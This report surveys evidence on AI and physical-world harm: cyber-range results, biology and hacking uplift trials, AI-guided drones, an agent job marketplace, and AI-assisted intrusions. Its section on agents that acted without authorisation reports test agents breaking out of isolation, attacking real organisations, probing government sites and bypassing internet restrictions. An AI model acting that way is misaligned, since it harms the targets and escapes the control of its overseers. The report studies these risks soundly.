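In the robot experiments, the researchers gave the model control of the machine. A misaligned agent or a criminal might first have to break into the computers that control it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where experts have planted weaknesses.

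One range, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. It has around 20 computers in four sections, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The attacker starts inside the network without passwords. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

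AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its score as 2 out of 10, but AISI later gave it as 3 out of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in results AISI published in May 2026.

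| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Not completed; average of 16 steps out of 32 | Not completed |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version** | 3 of 10 attempts; average of 22 steps | Not completed |
| **GPT-5.5** | 2 of 10 attempts, later 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, newer version** | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog's summary of AISI's results, reports that the earlier Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computing sections of Cooling Tower rather than the industrial ones. The early failures on Cooling Tower therefore don't show that industrial equipment is especially hard for AI to attack. A model that is generally better at breaking into computers may also get further into industrial networks, even if nobody has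 trained it on pumps and valves.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that finishes 3 out of 10 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The scores are clearer evidence that a complete attack is possible in these conditions than of how often it would work.

The conditions favour the attacker. AISI describes the ranges as small networks where the attacker already has access. It says they have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. The ranges therefore don't test whether a model can stay hidden. Tests can also affect real targets. Agents in AISI's own tests took 19 unsanctioned actions, including attacks on real people and organisations, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

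### From a simulation to a defended plant

An intruder at a defended plant has to avoid notice as well as find a way through. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5 per cent chance of catching the intruder at each of 32 steps. The chance of getting through every step unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. A model that succeeded 60 per cent of the time on an undefended network would then succeed about 12 per cent of the time on a defended one.

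A 12 per cent success rate might still be enough for an attacker who can easily try many plants. Ten independent attempts would have roughly a 70 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because operators who detect an attack at one plant could warn the others. But some small sites may have little more monitoring than the test ranges do.

An intruder who reaches the controls still has to get past the operators, the safety system and any mechanical interlocks. A simulated plant includes only the safeguards its builders put in, so finishing Cooling Tower doesn't show that an AI could get past all the safeguards at a real plant.

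Physical equipment also leaves less room for trial and error. On The Last Ones, AISI let some models use up to 100 million tokens in an attempt, enough to make and correct many mistakes. At a working plant, one wrong command could trip a breaker, stop production and bring engineers to the site. Astra had difficulty with real robots partly because it also lost the extra attempts. Perlo and colleagues also describe a "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in the physical world. An old plant with undocumented repairs could differ from its simulation in ways that neither the attacker nor the defenders expect.

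How much these obstacles matter depends on what the attacker wants. To make a chemical plant explode, an AI would have to defeat the systems that shut the plant down safely, but to cut off a town's water or electricity, it might only have to trigger a safety shutdown. Mechanical safety systems can prevent the worst accidents at a site and still leave people without service, so engineers also need a way to restart the plant without the compromised computers.

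## Trials of how much AI helps people attempt harmful tasks

An uplift trial compares people with and without AI. Anthropic's robot dog experiment did this too, but uplift trials usually have many more participants. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, so talent and motivation should be roughly equal in both. One group can use AI and the internet, and the control group can use only the internet.

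Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a harmless task that takes similar skills. They also register in advance what will count as success. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report only the one that came out as they hoped.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies. The interviewees said that AI companies update their models in the middle of a trial and that people in the control group can easily open a chatbot. They also said that studies tend to blur the difference between how much a model helps people now and how much it would help them after a few years of practice with AI. They didn't expect to publish 3 of the 16 studies they discussed, for commercial or security reasons, so the public record is incomplete.

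### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest published laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. Each had one representative on the advisory board, and Hong and colleagues say funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

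The 153 participants had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half studied biological subjects, so they probably knew more biology than a typical member of the public. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For the control group, the staff blocked every AI tool that they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines.

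Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence.

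The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for the virus task after the trial ended but before they learned who had been in which group, so they couldn't have picked a standard to favour one side.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain the differences. The largest clear gap was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and this difference was statistically significant. This last result calls for some caution, because people whose work is going badly may be more likely to stop coming.

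Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's chances, made no difference or more than doubled them. Under the model, the probability that AI helped was 85.5 per cent.

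The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets started sooner is likely to be ahead at many later steps too. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend that is not statistically significant, which seems fair.

The nine people who completed the core sequence did not show that they could make a dangerous virus. They didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some tasks and separated them from one another. Still, five of the nine succeeded without AI, so a well-stocked laboratory, the web and eight weeks were enough for about one novice in fifteen to complete the stand-in tasks.

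### Why nine successes settle so little

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, or about 14 people against 31. The trial would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. In a companion study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records expected 12 and 27 per cent. Almost everyone overestimated how well the novices would do.

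The control group has five successes in every row of the table, while the number in the AI group varies. Apart from the top row, the figures are hypothetical. The p-value is the chance that the AI group would have at least the number of successes shown, out of the same total, if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Successes among 77 people with AI | Success rate | Relative to the control group | p-value |
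|---|---|---|---|
| **4 (the actual result)** | 5.2% | 0.8 times | 0.76 |
| **7** | 9.1% | 1.4 times | 0.39 |
| **10** | 13.0% | 2.0 times | 0.14 |
| **13** | 16.9% | 2.6 times | 0.04 |

Even if AI had doubled the number of successes, the result would not have been statistically significant. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the control group. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success this rare, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 novices in each group, all spending eight weeks in a laboratory, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

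The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but much better evidence against a very large effect. The interval for the core sequence ran from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate, so a tenfold gain from mid-2025 models looks very unlikely for people like these participants.

### Plans and answers on paper

Written trials are quicker and cheaper, and the early ones also found little effect. In a 2024 RAND exercise, 15 small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some using a language model and the web and others using only the web. The difference between the two groups was far from significant (p = 0.64), according to a comparison of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports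 a trial that OpenAI ran in 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Critics could reasonably cite these results as evidence that information was not the main obstacle.

Later models helped more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* also lists a 2025 trial by Anthropic that found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not report a significance test for these ratios. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a written planning task with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own products in both cases, but a company trying to make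 its models look safe would be unlikely to want either result.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by researchers from two universities, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

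UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar effect when non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. People with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a probability of 54 per cent, or 2.7 times the original 20 per cent.

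AISI also checked some AI-written plans in a real laboratory and found them feasible. This is evidence that the instructions can work, but not that the people who asked for them could carry them out.

### Why good answers can fail at the bench

By 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written tests. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work developed with 57 expert virologists. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial had access to o3 but didn't complete more core sequences than the control group.

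Both results can be true because the expert who writes a test question has already done much of the work by choosing the details that matter and putting them in technical language. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details to mention, or even that the experiment has failed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes a related criticism of tests built from charts and images that scientists selected for publication, since everyday results are often much harder to read. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than novices using them, which means that much of the models' ability was lost before any lab work began.

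Novices also find it hard to recognise a bad answer. In Hong and colleagues' DNA task, the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert could have caught some of these mistakes.

Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used AI more weren't more likely to keep cells alive. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

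*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, found from chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks that poor practical skill caused only a minority of the failures. In the AI group, 60 people reached the stage of requesting materials in the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, and only 12 succeeded, which suggested that about four in five had failed at the practical work. But many had requested wrong materials as well as right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29).

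That figure may be too optimistic about the rest, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. But AI developers can fix bad advice even if users' manual skills don't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written questions.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the control group learned to keep cells alive without AI or a teacher, but the fact that so few people in either group completed all three core tasks counts against it.

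The obvious way to find out more would be a laboratory trial with 2026 models, but Rodriguez and colleagues still describe such trials as something for the future. Transformer reports that AISI's internal studies found novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI. Without a success rate for people who had no AI, this doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory trial found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants.

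Written tests can't substitute for laboratory trials for long. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test items on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses no longer give researchers new information about the models, although the hardest ones still do. Laboratory trials remain informative, but they are slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, when newer models were already available.

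### Trials of computer attacks

Computer attacks don't need a laboratory, so success in a simulated attack is much closer to success in practice. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned and RAND ran with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each with several stages. Half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

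Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. This trial therefore had the same weakness as the laboratory trial, since two groups that both score close to zero can't differ by much.

Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every stage. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and they leave out everyone who gave up. Half of the people with AI also had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those people had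 to follow up three or more times, losing time that someone using a model without safeguards wouldn't lose.

A large hacking competition showed the opposite pattern. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, and found that agents helped experienced teams most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says this may be the largest controlled dataset of its kind. But Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use agents, so the teams that had them may have differed in other ways. RAND's trial is better evidence about cause, though its result for novices is uncertain.

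RAND's trial was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The people in the original trial had up to eight hours and mostly failed the harder challenges. The researchers put no meaningful expertise into their instructions to the agent, and otherwise helped only by dealing with programs that had stopped responding.

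The retest had no human participants or control group, so it wasn't an uplift trial. One model also built on progress a different model had made on a target, which may have made some of the attacks quicker and cheaper. But the retest still shows why chatbot trials can be a poor guide to how much agents help. A chatbot user has to understand the advice, type the commands and work out what went wrong, while an agent does all of this itself. A novice only has to install the agent, which a chatbot can help with, and describe the goal.

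The simulated systems had known weaknesses and no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

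## Recorded cases of AI reaching the physical world

Real cases show who has used AI with machines so far and for what purpose, whereas experiments show what AI can do under conditions that researchers choose. The real cases differ in what the AI did and whose aim it served.

| Case | What the AI did | Whose aim | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026** | Selected an object to strike near a site that people had picked | The Russian forces' | Three deaths |
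| **Ukrainian drone test near Bakhmut** | Selected its own targets, according to a manufacturer | The Ukrainian operators' | Two deaths |
| **Alleged plot against a White House event, 2026** | Nothing reported | The defendants', allegedly | None |
| **Robot vacuums in 24 countries, 2026** | Helped a hobbyist with software | The hobbyist's | Access to about 7,000 machines |
| **RentAHuman, 2026** | May have posted some of the job offers | Often unknown | Few completed tasks |
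| **Agents that exceeded their permissions, 2026** | Broke into real organisations' computers | The agents' own, during tests | None reported |

### Drones that select their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line, and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer investigated the attack for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team told him that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software selected the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise from images.

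The drone never reached the tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get round a building near the petrol station. Saying that an AI decided to kill these three people would therefore be misleading. Russian operators sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, and the drone they relied on to complete the attack flew into a wall. Ruberry's (2026) title, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is accurate for the last part of the flight but could make readers forget that the operators chose the destination.

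The evidence that the drones were autonomous comes from their wreckage. They had no antennas, which made air defence commanders suspect that nobody was steering them. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the New York Times investigation, adds that about six drones flew together that day and that none gave off radio signals. The missing antennas alone are weak evidence of autonomy, because a drone can follow a preprogrammed route without one. But a drone on a preprogrammed route wouldn't need the small Nvidia computer that investigators found.

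Even the computer could have been used only for navigation, since it held images of the terrain that let the drone follow landmarks and stay on course. The code is better evidence that the drone could select targets. Ukrainian officials said that the data on the module was unencrypted and that they could see which types of object the drone would recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, but photographs can't show what the software did. The account of the software comes mainly from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, and from the experts Kramer consulted.

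Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her claim covers only Russian drones and civilian deaths, and an autonomous weapon may have killed people earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report about a test near Bakhmut some two years earlier. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer says that in this one-off test, ten drones flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers.

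Many other drones in the war use some AI, but they leave the choice of target to a person. The main arrangements are these:

| Kind of drone | What people decide | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Piloted by radio or cable** | The route and the target | Nothing about the target |
| **Preprogrammed** | The coordinates to hit | Nothing about the target |
| **"Last mile" AI** | The target | How to reach it in the final stage |
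| **Zaporizhzhia drone** | The petrol station and the types of object to attack | Which object to strike |
| **Bakhmut test, as described** | The area | Which targets to attack |

Russia and Ukraine were both using last-mile AI before the fully autonomous drones appeared. The software takes over after a remote pilot has selected the target, so the drone can finish its attack even if it loses contact with the pilot. Full autonomy still seems to be at the testing stage. Ukrainian air defence experts told the New York Times that Russia began test flights of AI-guided versions of the mass-produced Molniya drone in May 2026. Russia had started testing self-targeting on another model, the V2U, a few months earlier, and some of those tests covered only the last mile. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots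 and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died.

La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma* cites an article by the former CIA director David Petraeus and the analyst Isaac Flanagan about a Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, reportedly the first carried out entirely with unmanned systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions, but people controlled the vehicles remotely. Counting every unmanned weapon as autonomous would therefore greatly overstate how much AI decides.

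Petraeus and Flanagan explain that both sides want more autonomy because jamming and air defences are so common that no commander can rely on continuous human control. Pilots have also become prime targets, and an autonomous drone doesn't need one. Nobody can jam the controls of a drone that receives no signals, or seize it by radio in flight, but its owner also loses the safeguard of being able to call it off. An AI or a person who wanted to misuse such drones would have to change the drones' software or instructions before launch.

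Rights groups and the International Red Cross oppose AI weapons that have no person in the loop, because the software would in effect be interpreting the laws of war. Some experts reply that AI could make weapons safer, since an AI system can examine a target before striking, while an artillery shell hits whatever is below it. That benefit depends on what developers train the system to recognise. A drone that can identify a propane tank won't necessarily turn away if a student is standing nearby.

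A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups. The company doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence also found one in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, long after Western export restrictions began. Since sanctions haven't kept the module out of Russian weapons, smaller groups can probably buy it too, though they would still need working software, an aircraft and explosives.

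### The alleged drone plot against a White House event

A criminal case from June 2026 shows how hard the other parts can be to obtain. The Justice Department alleges that a group planned to murder President Trump, Vice President Vance and other prominent people at UFC Freedom 250, a mixed martial arts event hosted by the White House on 14 June. Prosecutors say the group meant to use drones carrying explosives to force an evacuation and then shoot people as they fled. JNS's *Eight indicted in alleged plot to attack UFC Freedom 250 event* reports that the eight accused men are aged 19 to 32 and come from six states.

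The event went ahead without an attack. Reuters' *FBI says it thwarted plot to attack White House UFC event* (2026) reports that authorities discovered the plot after one suspect's mother called local police because she was worried about her son's weapons purchases and the people he was talking to online. DroneXL (2026) found that the first court papers described guns and marked-up maps, but no confirmed explosive drones.

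In two later complaints, the Justice Department charged the men who were supposed to provide the drones. It says that William Falkner conspired to obtain and fly them and that Jordan Rincker agreed to make parts. *Justice Department charges two more in alleged plot to attack White House* (Lybrand and Rabinowitz, 2026) reports that Falkner told the group they had five drones, that good ones would cost $200 to $300 each, and that he could control more than 40 at a time by himself. The department doesn't allege in its complaint that he had any drones or explosives. Rincker had accepted a 3D printer and over $1,000, and the group's alleged leader introduced him as "our manufacturer". After his arrest, Rincker told officers that he had been lying, had no explosives and didn't know how to build drones.

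These accounts describe encrypted chats, social media, guns and a 3D printer, but none describes AI playing a part in the plot. One person would need a lot of automation to fly 40 drones, but Falkner's claim may have been a boast. The case is therefore evidence that people accused of planning violence were interested in drones, but not that AI helped them.

The case is relevant to the argument about cheap tools. If the allegations are true, these men had the motive and could afford drones at the price Falkner quoted, but the man they relied on to build them lacked the skill. An AI tool might have coached him, but it couldn't have supplied the explosives or stopped a worried mother from making a phone call. More capable drones would matter mainly if they let one person do what this plot needed a group to do.

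### A shared flaw in robot vacuums

Earlier in 2026, a hobbyist using Claude Code gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries. He was trying to control his own vacuum and found that his access also worked on other people's. The AI helped him with the software, but the aim was his own and harmless.

The number of machines matters more than what they could do. One person reached all of them, in thousands of homes, through a single shared flaw, as in Vermeer and colleagues' scenarios. A humanoid robot connected to its maker just as carelessly would be vulnerable in the same way, with far worse consequences.

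The case is weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed. Nobody compared the hobbyist with one who had no coding agent, so Claude Code may have made the discovery possible or only made it quicker. Project Fetch suggests that such help can be considerable. Either way, the main safeguard is for the manufacturer to check that each user can command only their own device.

### Hiring people through an online marketplace

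An AI without a robot could try to hire a person. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks for people, choose workers and handle payments. Within two weeks, the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 task offers publicly visible on 20 February.

They found that 99 offers, or 32.7 per cent, came through software channels rather than the ordinary website. This share doesn't measure how many offers AI agents wrote, because a person can use a software channel and an AI agent can operate a website through a browser. The site's labels didn't help identify AI agents, because they described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 from the software channels.

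Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for signs of automation. In the software channels, 42 per cent of offers came within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17 per cent on the website. Some accounts reused nearly identical wording, and some asked workers to send results straight to a computer program. These patterns make automation likely for several accounts, but an ordinary script written by a person could produce all of them. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge they can't rule out a human operator, so the study contains no proven case of an AI hiring someone on its own initiative.

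Some of the offers were odd and harmless. An account called "Clawdia" posted an offer for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote, "I need a body." A third posted seven offers for people to call a public library and confirm its opening hours.

Others were plainly abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted them into six kinds:

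| Kind of abuse | Offers | Median pay per worker | Most places in one offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Creating fraudulent accounts** | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| **Impersonating someone at work** | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
| **Reconnaissance and checking facts** | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| **Manipulating social media** | 5 | $1 | 500 |
| **Getting round login checks** | 1 | $60 | 1 |
| **Referral fraud** | 5 | $4 | 50 |

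The reconnaissance category is broad enough to include the library calls. The median price of $25 per worker is for all the offers, excluding two jokes priced at around a million dollars, although the paper's summary gives it as the median for abusive tasks. Four of the six kinds of abuse had a lower median. The numbers of offers in the table add up to 35, but a later part of the paper counts 51 abuse cases, so between about 12 and 17 per cent of the offers were abusive.

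That share may not be unusual. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found around 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary hiring website, involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk. The definitions differ and that research is more than a decade old, but it counts against the idea that AI created this market. The added risk from RentAHuman would come from speed and convenience. A program can advertise on the open web to people in many countries at once, and the workers see only their own small task.

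Few offers led to recorded work. They had room for 12,049 workers in total, but only a small fraction of those places were filled. Of the 37 offers marked as completed, 35 recorded no hired worker, perhaps partly because some people did the work without being hired or paid. One of the researchers applied for a task by following an Instagram page, as the offer required, and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. A poster who wanted only the follow would already have it by then. Posters can get small online tasks done for free this way, but the method would be much less reliable for a long or dangerous job.

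A later count, YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), gives a better idea of how much of the work was physical. YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that advertised an actual task. Of these, 48.5 per cent required action in the physical world. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled, so the listings show what posters wanted rather than what workers did. Two competing websites had almost no listings.

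By then the labels had become slightly more informative, with 72 of the 779 listings attributed to an agent or a bot. YeckehZaare found that 75 per cent of these asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of listings labelled human. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names and YeckehZaare chose what to compare after seeing the data. The labels also don't show who supervised a task, so a person may have been directing any of the supposed agents.

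Many posters wanted evidence that the worker had done the job. Of the 779 listings, 37 per cent required photographs and 31 per cent required proof of identity. An AI would have reason to ask for such evidence because it can't visit the place to check. But photographs and names leave a trail, which would make it harder for a misaligned AI to hide what it was doing.

Screening could stop the crudest offers. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, based mostly on keywords, which flagged all 51 abuse cases and only one harmless offer. They wrote the rules after reading the same offers, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. They also acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request to avoid being flagged. Such rules can't catch a harmful project divided into innocent tasks either, because a burglar's request to photograph a building looks the same as an architect's.

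### Agents that acted without authorisation

The clearest cases of AI systems pursuing aims that nobody gave them come from AI companies' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

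METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. They were apparently not aiming to harm Hugging Face, but they meet the definition of misaligned AI because OpenAI didn't intend them to attack a real company to pursue their goal. The incident also shows that people may be slow to notice what their agents have done. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A week's delay would matter more if the target were a system that can cause physical damage in minutes.

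Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports similar incidents, in which three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, broke into real organisations during incorrectly set up tests. The incidents went back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had asked the models to hack and had failed to confine the hacking, so part of the blame lies with the tests rather than with the models' aims.

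OpenAI's problems continued after the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) describes agents that probed US government websites over the summer. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September another agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models.

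UK AISI has measured how often this behaviour occurs in simulations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off for the Astra test, so the rate for the public version could be much lower. Agents in AISI's tests have also attacked real targets.

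The accounts of these incidents describe agents reaching computers, websites and other software, but none describes an agent moving a robot, changing a setting at an industrial plant or damaging physical equipment. This offers limited reassurance about what agents could do, because these agents weren't trying to reach machinery. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview has already completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Other agents have got out of tests on ordinary networks, and an agent that got out of an industrial test would have instructions to interfere with equipment. Companies that run such tests therefore have good reason to keep them physically disconnected from any network that leads to a working plant.

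## Recorded cases of people using AI tools to attack

Most of the detailed evidence about people attacking with AI concerns computer break-ins, because investigators can often recover the attacker's instructions and the commands that followed. Three operations are especially well described. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed an espionage campaign that the company calls GTG-1002. The Israeli company Gambit Security investigated a theft of Mexican government records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes GTG-10007, a group that targeted about 50 organisations.

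| Operation | Attackers | What the AI did | Damage | What the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GTG-1002** | A professional group working for the Chinese state, according to Anthropic | 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | Invented or exaggerated findings |
| **Mexican records** | One unidentified person | Ran 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 prompts | Data from nine agencies, though two authorities deny a breach | Wrote tools that needed repeated fixes, and failed to get into a waterworks' control gateway |
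| **GTG-10007** | A Chinese-speaking group that included two computing students | Looked for victims and software flaws, even while its owners were away | Student data, citizens' records and access to a retailer's systems | Anthropic reports no errors |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

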